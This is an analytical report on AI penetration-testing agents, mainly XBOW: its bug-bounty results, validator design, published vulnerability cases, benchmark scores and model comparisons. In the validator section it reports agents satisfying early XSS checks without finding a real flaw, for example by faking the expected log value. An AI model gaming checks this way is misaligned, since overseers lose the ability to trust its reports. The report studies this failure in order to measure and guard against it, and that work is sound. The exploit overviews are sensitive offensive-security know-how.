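Dolan-Gavitt rated the checks for XSS, open redirects and cache poisoning as good for bug bounties. SQL injection, SSRF, file reading and RCE can also be checked from outside, but he said these checks produced somewhat more false positives. For example, a slow reply may come from a busy server rather than a vulnerability.

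This explains much of the 78%. On HackerOne, where XBOW could not plant flags, XSS was both the most common class on the platform and one of the easiest to prove. On Docker Hub, where planted flags made file reading, SSRF and RCE as easy to prove as XSS, its share was 52%. The comparison is imperfect because the targets differed and the agents had source code on Docker Hub. HackerOne offers a simpler explanation, that hackbots are good at matching known patterns such as reflected XSS. Both probably contribute, but SQL injection is an equally well-known pattern and hackbots reported much less of it.

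Designing a validator involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed flaws. To check an agent's claim that it can read files on a server, XBOW could ask for a request that returns one standard system file. This evidence is easy to supply, but the validator could easily accept a false claim. XBOW could instead ask for a short program that takes any file name and returns that file's contents from the server. Few false claims would pass this test, but it would reject a real flaw that exposes only some of the files.

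Agents also found ways to satisfy a validator without finding a flaw. Dolan-Gavitt described three cases, all involving early versions of the XSS check:

- The check did not look at what type of address the agent had supplied. The agent submitted one that was itself a piece of script, so the browser ran it without any help from the target.
- The researchers had switched off the browser's same-origin policy, which stops one site from interfering with another's pages. The agent discovered that it could rewrite the browser's history, presumably so that a page from elsewhere seemed to belong to the target.
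- The check accepted the number 666 in the browser's log as proof that a script had run, and the agent got the number to appear there without a real XSS flaw.

As Dolan-Gavitt remarked, cheating is easier than finding an unknown flaw. Planted flags are hard to fake because random strings are hard to predict, but an external check catches only the kinds of cheating its author anticipated.

Even a perfect validator can confirm something that is not a flaw. Many programs for home storage devices deliberately let users read every file on the device. If an agent retrieves a planted file through one of these programs, its report is accurate, but the maintainer has nothing to fix. "Zero false positives" in the talk's title therefore means that the agent did what it claimed to have done. XBOW also said in its June 2025 announcement that some of its validators used a language model, so ordinary code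 did not do all the checking.

### Flaws that depend on an application's purpose

For some vulnerability classes, there is no obvious evidence to ask for. When an IDOR lets a customer open a neighbour's invoice, the server receives a valid login and a well-formed request and returns a page, just as it does when the customer opens their own. This is a flaw only because the customer was not supposed to see the neighbour's invoice, and nothing in the server's reply shows that.

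Muñoz (2026), in *Getting to “Should I?”, Instead of “Can I?”*, described how XBOW tried to deal with this. Muñoz had spent about an hour on a single suspected IDOR, reading public documents and asking colleagues, to become reasonably confident that the data should have been private. XBOW's first automatic version had a language model list arguments for and against each finding and then decide. This worked better than the company expected, but the model had no information about how the application was meant to behave.

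In the later version, agents first log in as different kinds of user, such as an administrator, a manager and a customer. They use the application normally and write down what each role can do. When another agent reports a possible IDOR, the validator compares the report with these notes. Muñoz reports that false positives dropped significantly but gives no figures.

One weakness of the method is that the notes record what the application permits, which may differ from what its owner wants. If a company's website mistakenly shows every employee's salary on an ordinary menu, the exploring agent could record this as normal behaviour. Only someone who knows what the company intended could correct the note.

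Owners can supply some of that knowledge by planting a secret, such as in a private field of another customer's account. An agent that returns the secret has crossed a boundary the owner cares about. In its instructions, XBOW calls this "the only way" to find and prove some types of flaw, including business logic flaws. But Dolan-Gavitt's rule of thumb is that the technique applies to breaches of confidentiality. A customer who claims a refund twice takes money without revealing a secret, so planting one would not help prove the flaw.

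Finding access-control flaws also requires working accounts, often several. Thacker and JD found that at one point 80% of their agent's computing budget went on trying to log in to sites that block automated logins. They say that keeping the agent logged in improved the quality of its findings more than anything else, including better models. PentesterLab (2026) notes that agents sharing an account can also interfere with each other, for example by changing the password or breaking the session the others are using. Part of the gap in 2025 may therefore have come from login and session problems more than from reasoning.

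### What changed by late 2026

XBOW's default attacks changed little at first. XBOW's *Attack types*, which describes the product in mid-2026, lists seven defaults: file inclusion (a way of reading files on the server), RCE, cache poisoning, open redirect, SSRF, XSS and SQL injection. IDOR was optional. Dolan-Gavitt had presented validators for the same seven kinds of flaw a year earlier.

XBOW's *Vulnerability classification*, a longer list from November 2026, has 63 entries. Nine are for information only, such as unusual settings that XBOW does not try to exploit. Ordinary code checks the findings in 15 of the other 54 classes, including XSS, SQL injection, SSRF, XXE, path traversal and open redirect. AI agents check the findings in the remaining 39, where XBOW warns that some false positives are possible. In 2025, Dolan-Gavitt had allowed for this use of AI to check findings, noting that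 Google and OpenAI models that checked their own work had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The list also shows that access control covers several problems. A program tests for missing authorisation, where an application doesn't check permissions at all, perhaps because the program can repeat a request without the necessary permission and see whether it works. AI agents judge incorrect authorisation, where the application checks permissions but makes the wrong decision. They also judge IDORs, a feature that was still in public preview in November.

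XBOW says in its introduction for security experts that a method must have low rates of false positives and missed flaws before general release. It also says that it runs the IDOR method only if the customer turns it on, so by its own standard, IDOR testing was not yet ready for general release. The list marks testing for business logic errors as generally available, but the introduction still recommends planted secrets as the only way to verify these errors clearly. The list shows which classes XBOW tries to find, but not how often it succeeds.

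Thacker and JD's results are better evidence that agents have moved beyond XSS. Their agent produced 126 findings in the first half of 2026, and they list 49 as critical and 39 as high. Of the about 50 findings they describe individually, only three are XSS, at least a dozen are IDORs, and many others involve missing or faulty permission checks.

The two hunters count 112 of the 126 findings (89%) as confirmed, but this is too high because it includes 35 duplicates, and the other 77 are reports that organisations had accepted or were still reviewing. Most of their agent's output was false even after the second agent had checked it, so they must have sorted it heavily before submitting anything. The 50 findings they chose to describe may also be more interesting than the rest.

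Despite those reservations, the results show that agents can find access-control flaws in large companies' systems, though confirming the flaws is still harder than finding them. Better models also helped. Thacker and JD say agents only helped them work faster until Anthropic released Claude 4.6, and then began to find flaws independently. Their account does not separate the effect of the model from the effects of longer searches and reliable logins.

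HackerOne still considers people better than AI at finding business-logic flaws. Sprague, its chief executive, told Zorz in November 2026 that AI is good at finding familiar bugs at scale but less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business operates. Sprague's examples included an approval that someone can bypass and several harmless-looking behaviours that together let an attacker take over an account. Sprague declined to predict how long the human advantage would last.

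Hunters broadly agree that AI tools are weak at finding business logic flaws. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 58% named business logic as something the tools were weakest at identifying, more than chose any other type of flaw. In the 2026 survey of 408 researchers, 72% called business logic flaws their fastest-growing category, and 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. Both the hunters, whose income depends on outperforming the tools, and HackerOne, which sells access to the hunters, have an interest in these results. But Thacker and JD's findings do not contradict the survey responses. Most of the flaws they describe are failures to check permission, which an agent can often discover by trying another user's identifier, and few require understanding a process such as refunds.

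The flaws that agents found most easily in 2025 are making up a smaller share of hunters' reports. Valid XSS reports on HackerOne fell by 14% in the year to June 2025, while valid IDOR reports rose by 29%. Programmes paid an average of about $635 per valid XSS report and $1,265 per valid IDOR report, including reports that earned nothing. HackerOne expects hackbots to speed up the decline of XSS and SQL injection by finding more of them automatically.

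### How serious XSS is

One could reasonably object that XSS is more serious than this discussion suggests. Microsoft's *Why XSS still matters* reports that the company dealt with more than 970 XSS cases between January 2024 and mid-2025. In the year to July 2025, XSS made up 15% of cases Microsoft rated important or critical, and the company paid $912,300 in bounties for it. The largest payment was $20,000, which Microsoft reserves for cases such as login-token theft or attacks that need no click from the victim.

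An attacker who uses cross-site scripting (XSS) to steal an administrator's login token can do whatever the administrator can do on that site. Microsoft has also seen bug hunters combine XSS with other flaws to do more damage than any one flaw could alone. So a count of XSS flaws can understate the danger, particularly if an attacker has other flaws to combine with them.

Microsoft's ratings also show the limits of this argument. Of the 265 XSS cases it rated important or critical that year, only two were critical. Under its guidelines, only attacks that expose highly confidential data without any action by the victim get the top rating, while XSS on public pages with no sensitive data is rated moderate or low. This fits XBOW's record on HackerOne, where the most common severity was medium.

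RCE matters more than XSS for an attack on a network, but it made up a small share of the 2025 figures. XBOW's agents have since found more serious examples. XBOW reports that in 2026 Microsoft credited it with three critical RCE flaws, two in Bing Images and one in a system for pricing devices. Microsoft scored each 9.8 out of 10, and an attacker could have exploited the two in Bing Images over the internet without an account or any user action.

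## Which targets gave way

HackerOne listed hundreds of thousands of possible targets in 2025, far more than XBOW had the resources to test. XBOW built software to choose which targets its agent should test, and the agent's results depended a good deal on those choices.

### How XBOW chose its targets

XBOW began with the scope lists of HackerOne's programmes. It expanded each listed domain into subdomains, the separate sites that an organisation runs under one name, such as shop.example.com and mail.example.com. Software then scored each site on several signs:

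- its appearance and the technology it ran on
- the number of endpoints the agent could reach
- whether it had a login form
- how the server answered requests and where it redirected visitors
- whether it had protections such as a web application firewall, a filter that blocks requests resembling known attacks

XBOW scored sites to get the best return on a start-up's limited resources. It did not publish the scoring weights, so it is unclear whether a firewall raised or lowered a site's score.

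Large organisations often have several near-identical sites online, including staging copies, where developers try out changes before release. XBOW grouped these using SimHash, which gives pages with similar content similar short fingerprints, and compared screenshots in much the same way. The agent could then concentrate on distinct sites. This lost little, because a flaw in one copy is likely to be in the others too.

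XBOW also looked for organisations that used a particular product. For Akamai's CloudTest, staff used search engines that catalogue internet-connected machines and found many installations, several at companies with bounty programmes (Jurado, 2025, *CVE-2025-49493*). A flaw in such a product can lead to a separate report for every organisation that runs it, so the "nearly 1,060 vulnerabilities" that XBOW says it submitted may include the same flaw several times. The company did not say how many were distinct.

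### Many targets or one

Let h be the chance that a target has a flaw the agent can find, and q the chance that a single attempt finds it. After n independent attempts, the chance of success against that target is h(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ). More attempts bring this closer to h but never above it, because retrying doesn't help if the target has no such flaw.

Suppose, for illustration, that h is 0.5% and q is 5%. An agent that made 100 attempts on each of 200,000 sites would break into nearly 1,000 of them. An attacker who had to break into one of those sites, chosen by someone else, would have about a 1 in 200 chance using the same agent and 100 attempts.

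Scoring widens the gap. In this example, 1,000 of the 200,000 sites have a flaw the agent can find. If XBOW could test only 10,000 sites and chose them at random, about 50 would have such a flaw. If scoring put half of all the flawed sites into the 10,000 tested, the agent would find flaws in 500 sites, ten times as many, without being any more skilled.

The objection is weaker when the assigned target is a large organisation, because the attacker can choose among its systems. If 500 systems face the internet and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a findable flaw, the chance that at least one has a flaw is about 92%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the systems share software and administrators, so their flaws tend to cluster. But the flaw could be in a system with no connection to anything the attacker wants, such as a recruitment site.

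### Five published cases

XBOW has described some of its finds in detail. The severity ratings below come from Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2025-0133 PAN-OS*, Apache's *Server-Side Request Forgery and Cross-Site Scripting* and Redmine's security page, each for its own product. The CloudTest rating comes from *CVE-2025-49493* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

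| Product | What it does | Where the agent found the flaw | Flaw | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalProtect | Connects staff to their employer's network from outside | Live system on HackerOne | Reflected XSS | Low, or medium with an optional feature |
| CloudTest | Tests how websites cope with heavy traffic | Live systems | XXE | Medium |
| Druid | Stores and analyses large amounts of data | Test copy | SSRF | Medium |
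| Redmine | Manages projects | Test copy | Broken access control | High |
| TiTiler | Turns satellite and aerial images into map tiles | Live system on HackerOne | RCE | Critical, according to XBOW |

XBOW pointed its agent at the login page of a GlobalProtect virtual private network (VPN) and asked it to look for cross-site scripting (XSS) flaws (Muñoz, 2025, *Breaking the Shield*). Such pages normally face the internet because staff use them to connect from outside. The agent found nothing useful on the login page, so it tried other addresses on the server, many of which the model had learned from its training data. One returned a short message that looked static, and Muñoz admits he would probably have moved on. The agent instead tried a list of plausible inputs and found that the server copied one into its reply without making it safe. After more failures, it got a browser to run the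 copied text as script. It then found the same flaw in a second input and at a second address.

This was the only flaw XBOW named when it announced that it had reached first place on HackerOne. It described the flaw as a previously unknown vulnerability "affecting over 2,000 hosts". Palo Alto Networks rates its severity as low. An attacker could create a link that seems to lead to a company's own VPN page and use it to steal passwords, but only if an employee clicked on it. The attacker could not alter the VPN's settings or shut it down. The base severity score is 5.1 out of 10, which the vendor lowered to 2.0, as the scoring system allows when only a demonstration of an attack exists. For customers who use Clientless VPN, a feature that lets staff connect through a browser alone, the two scores are 6.9 and 5.5.

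XBOW's number measures how widespread the flaw was, and the vendor's rating reflects what an attacker could do with it, so both can be right. Muñoz also names phishing and script running in users' browsers as the consequences. The agent had found a way to make fraudulent links more convincing, but a reader of the announcement could easily conclude that it had broken into 2,000 corporate VPNs.

Palo Alto Networks' response to the flaw is better evidence of the agent's abilities than the flaw itself. The company published its advisory on 14 May 2025, according to the CVE Program's *PAN-OS* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. As a stopgap, it gave customers a filter that recognised the attack. XBOW ran its agent again, and within a few minutes the agent found a version of the attack that the filter let through. Palo Alto Networks has since updated the filter to catch more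 variants and repaired the software. In the retest the agent quickly got around a fixed list of patterns, but it did not face people who were watching and changing the defences as it worked.

In CloudTest, the agent found a service that accepted messages in XML, a format for structured data. Most of its attempts to make the server follow a reference hidden in a message failed, but eventually the server returned an error message containing the contents of one of its own system files. Jurado calls the vulnerability critical but says it "wasn't complex to exploit", and INCIBE lists a score of 5.8. Akamai's release notes of 2 June, *Enhancements and bug fixes* (2025), mention the repair but give no rating.

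Jurado reports that Akamai repaired every installation quickly and supported XBOW's decision to publish the technical details on 30 June. Although an agent had found the flaw, repeating the attack required only the published description. CrowdSec's *CloudTest* (2025), a page from a company that collects reports of attacks, counts 116 internet addresses that tried to exploit the flaw, the first on 3 August.

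XBOW's agent found the Druid and Redmine flaws in copies that the company's researchers ran themselves, not through HackerOne. Dolan-Gavitt explained in his talk that the researchers gave the agent the source code and planted secret strings for it to retrieve. The Druid flaw was in a feature that passes administrators' requests on to other servers. The feature built the destination address by joining pieces of text, so an attacker could write a request that went to a server of their choice. According to Apache, the attacker would have to be logged in, but the feature was on by default and the flaw was in every earlier version. XBOW's *CVE-2025-27888* attributes the find partly to the agent's knowledge of older published flaws.

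Redmine's project search function revealed details of private projects. Redmine credited XBOW's security team and fixed the flaw in two releases. It rated the flaw high, but it gave the same rating to two XSS flaws fixed at the same time, so its scale clearly differs from Palo Alto Networks'.

Dolan-Gavitt said the agent had also found a way to read files through another mapping program, MapProxy, in a demonstration version that some organisations had exposed on real servers. XBOW had heard nothing from MapProxy's maintainers after 90 days.

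TiTiler is the most serious of the five cases. It belonged to a HackerOne programme that XBOW does not name. Users can send TiTiler a formula for combining the colour bands of an image, and the server passes the formula to the numexpr software library. The library did not check its input properly, so an attacker could put program code in the formula and the server would run it. The agent needed fewer than 32 steps and 12 minutes, according to *Beyond the Bands* (Muñoz, 2025).

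XBOW's staff later traced the problem to a publicly known flaw in numexpr with a catalogue number from 2023. The agent's reasoning during the test had included the possibility that the server might be using an old, vulnerable version of that library. The agent did break into a live server, but through a flaw the operator could have read about beforehand.

The agent found a second flaw in TiTiler, which let it read files on the server. It made the program treat a file as an image and return the file's contents as shades of grey. Muñoz (2025) reports in *Another Byte Bites the Dust* that the search took 48 steps, with the decisive idea at step 41. A limit of 40 steps would therefore have made this run fail. Muñoz adds that a parallel run found the same flaw in a slightly different way.

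A weakness in a library such as numexpr can affect many systems. According to *MapRoot*, another team's account, nearly 100,000 GitHub projects depend on numexpr. That team used flaws in numexpr and a second library to run code in Microsoft's Planetary Computer, a platform for environmental data. They also found live TiTiler servers elsewhere, including at a large US university.

### Results by programme

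The five cases do not show how often the agent succeeded against a given organisation. The only such figures are for Disney (22 of 24 closed reports were valid, or 92%) and AT&T (3 of 43, or 7%), and they come from the Hacker News discussion that summarity started in June 2025. The gap is far too wide to be chance. But one reader made the counts, and XBOW's announcement gave no results by programme to check them against.

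AT&T's stricter scope rules probably account for part of the gap. Programmes also differ in how they close reports. One participant said Snapchat never marks a report as invalid, which would give any hunter a good record there.

Competition for AT&T's bounties may explain some of the rest. It may not be the main factor, though, since one reader thought the $5,000 top payment was decent but "still not much".

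AT&T's reasons for rejecting the other 40 reports would help to settle this, but they are not public. Many of those reports may have been duplicates or described flaws that the program excluded but an attacker could still have used, so the 7% does not show that AT&T's systems were hard to break into. Disney's 92% leaves out any sites where the agent found nothing, so it does not show that Disney's systems were easy to break into.

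### Were these hardened systems?

Waisman described HackerOne as offering "thousands of real, hardened targets". He said the open-source applications in XBOW's earlier tests were usually smaller and simpler than large production systems. His description of the HackerOne targets as hardened has some merit, because organisations that run bounty programmes have invited thousands of people to look for flaws, and those people have already reported many of the obvious ones. The agent also worked without source code on HackerOne.

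XBOW's other accounts suggest that "hardened" is too strong a word for the whole group. The company wrote in its June announcement that HackerOne's systems ranged from the latest technology to 30-year-old legacy systems. Its own list of targets included staging copies, and the TiTiler server had a publicly known weakness. "Production" accurately describes many of the targets, but some owners had evidently protected their systems much better than others.

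The best evidence for Waisman's view came later, from Microsoft's Bing. According to XBOW's *A Shell Is Worth a Thousand Images*, Bing's image search passed pictures from the public to a conversion program, which could run part of a specially made picture as a command. The agent used this to run commands with the highest privileges on several of Microsoft's production servers. Few companies spend more on security than Microsoft. XBOW says its findings put it among the top ten on Microsoft's bounty leaderboard, as the only AI there. Microsoft says it has fully fixed one of the two Bing flaws and that users don't need to do anything.

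XBOW points out that the weakness at Microsoft was the same kind that a well-known attack on image converters had used ten years earlier. The hard part was working out, from error messages and other indirect signs, that such a converter was running behind the search page. Even a well-funded owner can therefore leave an old weakness in a neglected component, and a persistent agent can find it.

### What the targets had in common

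All the live systems were reachable from the internet, so the agent could send them requests without a stolen password or a foothold inside the organisation. The test copies of Druid and Redmine were just as easy to reach, because XBOW ran them itself.

The software was also familiar or built from familiar parts. The model had learned GlobalProtect's addresses from its training data and had information about past flaws in software like Druid and numexpr. The servers often supplied information the model lacked. TiTiler and CloudTest both provide machine-readable descriptions of the requests they accept. The agent read TiTiler's before choosing what to attack, and it used CloudTest's to format requests correctly after confirming the flaw. These cases are weak evidence of how an agent would perform against software with no public documentation, but they are relevant to the commercial products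 that armed forces and companies both use.

XBOW had permission to test the live systems on HackerOne, so it could work openly and send large numbers of requests without anyone risking arrest. The permission also came with restrictions, so on Bing's servers XBOW ran only commands that changed nothing and did not look at customers' data. A real attacker would have tried to go further, and the case does not show how far the agent could have got.

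Retries also mattered. The agent went through dozens of experiments on Bing, and in the Docker Hub search it tried each kind of attack 100 times on each application. A failed attempt usually only used up some of XBOW's computing time. On a guarded network, a failed attempt can also alert the defenders.

XBOW does not describe a defender noticing the agent and cutting off its access in any of these cases. The agent met automatic filters, and it lost access to one programme for breaking the rule against scanners, but nobody seems to have tried to remove it while it worked. How much this helped the agent probably depends on the length of the attack. In the TiTiler case, a security team would have had 12 minutes to notice the agent and respond before it could run its own code on the server. An intruder who has to stay inside a network for days, moving from one machine to the next, gives defenders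 much more time.

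## Controlled tests on web applications

HackerOne's records leave out the sites where XBOW's agent found nothing, so they cannot show how often it misses a flaw. Controlled tests can, because the people running them know that every target has one. In the earlier formula for repeated attempts, this means that h, the chance that the target has a findable flaw, is 1. The results show how well an agent attacks vulnerable applications, but not how many real applications are vulnerable.

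### The 104 challenges

XBOW first tried its agent on practice hacking exercises from providers such as PortSwigger and PentesterLab, and it solved 75% of them. De Moor recalled in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, that the score was so high that he suspected the model was repeating answers from its training data. XBOW therefore hired several penetration-testing firms to write new challenges. Waisman (2024) reports in *XBOW validation benchmarks* that the firms received a list of vulnerability classes to cover and designed the rest themselves.

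The test set contains 104 small web applications, each with a flag that an attacker can reach only by exploiting a flaw. *Mako* (Narisetty and Kore, 2026) counts 23 that involve cross-site scripting (XSS), 18 default passwords, 15 insecure direct object references (IDOR) and seven business logic. Only eight of the 104 are at the highest of three difficulty levels.

In August 2024 XBOW compared its agent with five professional testers, who had 40 hours to solve a set of challenges. The most senior, Federico Muttis, had over 20 years of experience and solved 85%. The agent also solved 85%, in 28 minutes. The next best tester solved 59%, and the five people together solved 87.5%. The agent beat everyone on the easy and medium challenges but did worse than Muttis on the hardest ones.

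The two times are not directly comparable. The agent finished 104 challenges in 28 minutes, which would be 16 seconds each if it took them one at a time, so it must have worked on many at once. XBOW did not publish the total computing time. The testers had about 23 minutes per challenge, and some of their misses may be due to the time limit. Elapsed time still matters to defenders, because anyone who could pay for the computing could have attacked the whole set in about the time a tester had for one challenge.

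XBOW published the challenges in September 2024 with a canary string, a marker that lets AI developers recognise the material and exclude it from training data.

Since then, general-purpose tools have overtaken XBOW's score. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, gave the challenges to Codex, OpenAI's ordinary coding agent, without adding any hacking software. They ran it twice with each of three models:

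| Model | Average score | Solved at least once | Cost of a solved challenge | Cost of a failed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 81 of 104 | $0.15 | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 92 of 104 | $0.25 | $1.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 99 of 104 | $0.44 | $3.47 |

The newer models had higher spending limits, but this explains little of the improvement. GPT-5.5 solved 89 challenges within GPT-5's limit of $0.75 per challenge.

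Specialised hacking systems still outscored Codex when both used the same model. MAPTA led by 9.6 percentage points with GPT-5, and PentestGPT V2 led by 5.2 points with GPT-5.2. But replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 added 25 points, and giving Codex extra security instructions lowered its score. De Moor had told Sequoia Capital that "most of the magic" in XBOW's product was in what the company had built around the models. On these challenges, at least, the model now matters more, so an attacker needs less specialised software than in 2024.

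Narisetty and Kore, of the security company LaunchSafe, reported that their system Mako had solved all 104 challenges. It did so partly by learning from its failures on the same set, with about 50 tools added or improved during the campaign. The eight hardest challenges took a median of two steps, fewer than the easy ones, because Mako already had a tool for each attack. Mako's score shows that software can perform all the attacks in the set, but it is poor evidence of how Mako would do on unfamiliar applications.

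The set no longer distinguishes between the strongest systems, and its age has caused other problems. Dhakal and colleagues planted new random flags so that a model could not submit an old one from memory, but it might still remember how to solve a challenge. They also had to repair about 40 applications that would not run, so different teams' scores may come from slightly different tests.

### Counting missed flaws

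XBOW's later test uses real open-source applications in which the company once found a flaw. The company freezes each application at the vulnerable version and runs its agent against it with different models. The agent passes only if it produces a working exploit that a validator confirms.

*GPT-5.5* (Ziegler, 2026), an XBOW report from April, found that GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18%, and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. In May, *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) added Mythos Preview, a larger Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations. With a limit of 80 actions, each a command or a script, it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. When both models also had the source code, it missed 55% fewer. If Opus 4.6 again missed 18% without the code, Mythos Preview missed about 10%, the same as GPT-5.5.

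XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle* gives the newest published figure, from July, when xAI's Grok 4.5 found roughly 93%. Grok 4.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 at the same number of steps, but GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead when XBOW spent more on each.

Ziegler prefers to compare models by their odds, the hit rate divided by the miss rate. Opus 4.6 found 82% of the flaws and missed 18%, so its odds were about 4.6 to 1. GPT-5.5 found 90%, only eight points more, but its odds were 9 to 1, nearly twice as high.

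Odds are a useful measure for a defender, who wants to find every flaw and benefits when fewer are missed. An attacker may need only one. If an application has three flaws and the agent's chances of finding them are independent, GPT-5, with a hit rate of 60%, would find at least one 94% of the time. GPT-5.5, with a hit rate of 90%, would do so 99.9% of the time. The older model was therefore already good enough for most attacks on an application with several such flaws.

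The miss rates probably make agents look better than they are. XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* describes the flaws in the test as ones the company had found before, so the test excludes any that were too subtle for XBOW to find. A 10% miss rate therefore does not mean that agents find 90% of all the flaws in an application. Newer models' training data may also include descriptions of some of these flaws, since XBOW reports its findings to the software's maintainers, who often publish an advisory.

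Results can be much worse for a single vulnerability class. *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports a test of IDOR detection by Semgrep, which sells code-analysis software. Semgrep used F1 scores, which combine the share of real flaws found with the share of reports that are correct. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, scored 39%, Anthropic's Claude Code scored 32%, and Semgrep's own system scored 53–61%. By contrast, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved all 15 IDOR challenges in XBOW's old set, but those challenges, unlike real applications, had flags that showed the agent when it had succeeded.

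XBOW's miss rates do not include false alarms. XBOW (2025) reported that after it adopted GPT-5, the share of false findings in its file-reading tests fell from 18% to zero. However, GPT-5 produced some XSS findings that the validator wrongly accepted.

The choice of budget can reverse the ranking of two models. Claude Opus 4.7 seemed weaker than Opus 4.6 when XBOW gave both the same number of turns, because Opus 4.7 did less in each turn. When XBOW gave them the same number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), Opus 4.7 did better (Ziegler, 2026, *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals*). Small differences between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

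XBOW also has an interest in good results. *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) repeated the GPT-5.5 figures while announcing that customers could now use that model through XBOW. XBOW judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good as a strong closed model from several months earlier, and government tests gave similar results. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found it comparable on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks to the best models released four months before it, including Opus 4.6. CAISI, a US government evaluator, also rated its abilities close to Opus 4.6's. These tests support XBOW's ranking of the models, but nobody outside the company has checked its miss rates.

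### With and without the live site

XBOW also tested how agents perform when they can only read an application's code or only interact with the running site. Taking away the live site hurt performance more than taking away the code, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. Without the site, Mythos Preview's performance dropped substantially, and the other models' performance dropped even more.

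This is probably because a working exploit depends on details that are hard to predict from the code. An agent with access to both the code and the live site reads the code to find a promising weakness, sends requests to see how the site behaves, and adjusts its exploit until it works. Without the site, it has to get those details right with no feedback. The result also suits XBOW, as Ziegler comes close to acknowledging, because the company sells live-site testing.

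If an attacker cannot probe a system, for example because it is on an isolated network, stolen source code would therefore only partly make up for the lack of access. The attacker could try to build a copy and probe that, as XBOW's researchers did with Druid and Redmine. Druid and Redmine are free to download, but an attacker would first have to obtain purpose-built military software, and possibly the equipment it runs on.

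Even a good copy might differ from the target in ways that matter. Ziegler points out that many exploitable flaws come from how a system is configured or installed, or from how harmless components fit together. An attacker who guessed the configuration wrong might find out only during the attack.

Better models make up for some missing information. GPT-5.5 without source code outperformed GPT-5 with it. With the code, GPT-5.5 found so many of the flaws that Ziegler called that version of the test "dead". Mythos Preview also handled the lack of a live site better than other models did. Missing information may therefore be becoming less of a handicap, though in May 2026 it was still a large one for the best model XBOW tested.

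### Cost

Mythos Preview was not the cheapest way to find flaws. Anthropic had said it would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and Ziegler found that a cheaper model given more time could be more accurate for less money. In XBOW's July comparison, Grok 4.5 found about 75% of the flaws for around $1, while its nearest rivals found 65%. For a few dollars, Grok 4.5 found close to 90%. GLM-5.2 was better value at the very lowest budgets.

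These prices apply to applications known to have a flaw. On real sites, most of the money goes on searches that find nothing, and these are expensive because the agent keeps trying. If one site in 200 had a findable flaw and each failed search cost $3.47, as it did for Codex with GPT-5.5, the agent would spend about $690 per flaw found. That is more than the $635 that HackerOne's programmes paid on average for a valid XSS report. Real sites are usually larger than the challenges, so the cost would probably be higher.

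The price of running a model matters to a bounty hunter or a criminal searching many sites for profit. But a state attacking one important network could afford to spend thousands of times as much on each system, so the price does little to protect that network.

### Judgement

Mythos Preview's judgement was less impressive than its ability to find flaws. XBOW asked models whether borderline scripts could be run safely, without affecting the target. Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, Opus 4.6 81.2% and Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, 90.1%. XBOW had tuned the instructions for Haiku, so Opus is the fairer comparison. According to Ziegler, Mythos Preview tended to interpret the rules literally, while Opus 4.6 followed their intent.

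The model was also better than many earlier ones at rejecting false findings, but it sometimes rejected real findings whose evidence did not formally meet its criteria, and it exaggerated the practical importance of others. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security companies testing similar models found that the models worked best alongside experienced researchers.

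Judgement also includes stopping when there is no hope of success. In XBOW's examples of such situations, GPT-5.5 persisted too long half as often as earlier GPT models or Opus.

### Native code and firmware

Most software in weapons, vehicles and network equipment is native code, which runs directly on a processor instead of through a website. Attacks on native code often exploit mistakes in how a program uses memory, so success against web applications does not guarantee success against these systems.

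In XBOW's tests on the code behind the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview found more real bugs than earlier models and raised fewer false alarms. XBOW also found that it reasoned well about firmware for unusual combinations of processor and operating system. Ziegler gives no success rates for either task.

*ExploitGym* gives agents an input that triggers a known flaw, which they must turn into a working exploit. The 898 flaws come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8, the part of Chrome that runs scripts. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). According to Anthropic, four academic institutions built the test, with contributions from researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

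In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym and 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have learned about the older software flaws used in ExploitBench during training, so it made a new version of that test with 20 serious V8 flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version.

Exposure in training may account for much of that drop, but probably not all of it. OpenAI notes that some of the new flaws may not allow an attacker to run code, in which case no model could score 100%. The 39% score was still far above that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

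Attackers rarely have the source code of a weapon or a router, so they have to reverse engineer it, working out what the software does from the compiled program. On SRE-Bench, a test of this skill, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Secret source code is therefore less of an obstacle than it used to be, provided the attacker can get the compiled program.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, worked with OpenAI to test Astra on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model met 86 of 226 objectives, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". These levels are predictions of difficulty, which may be why Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the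 medium ones.

The agent's successes included finding a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system. The flaw let the agent run commands on the server, though an attacker would first need network access to the server.

OpenAI and Irregular describe Astra's limits differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also reports that in expert-led assessments, Astra ran its own code in hardened browsers and gained extra privileges on hardened operating systems. Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target.

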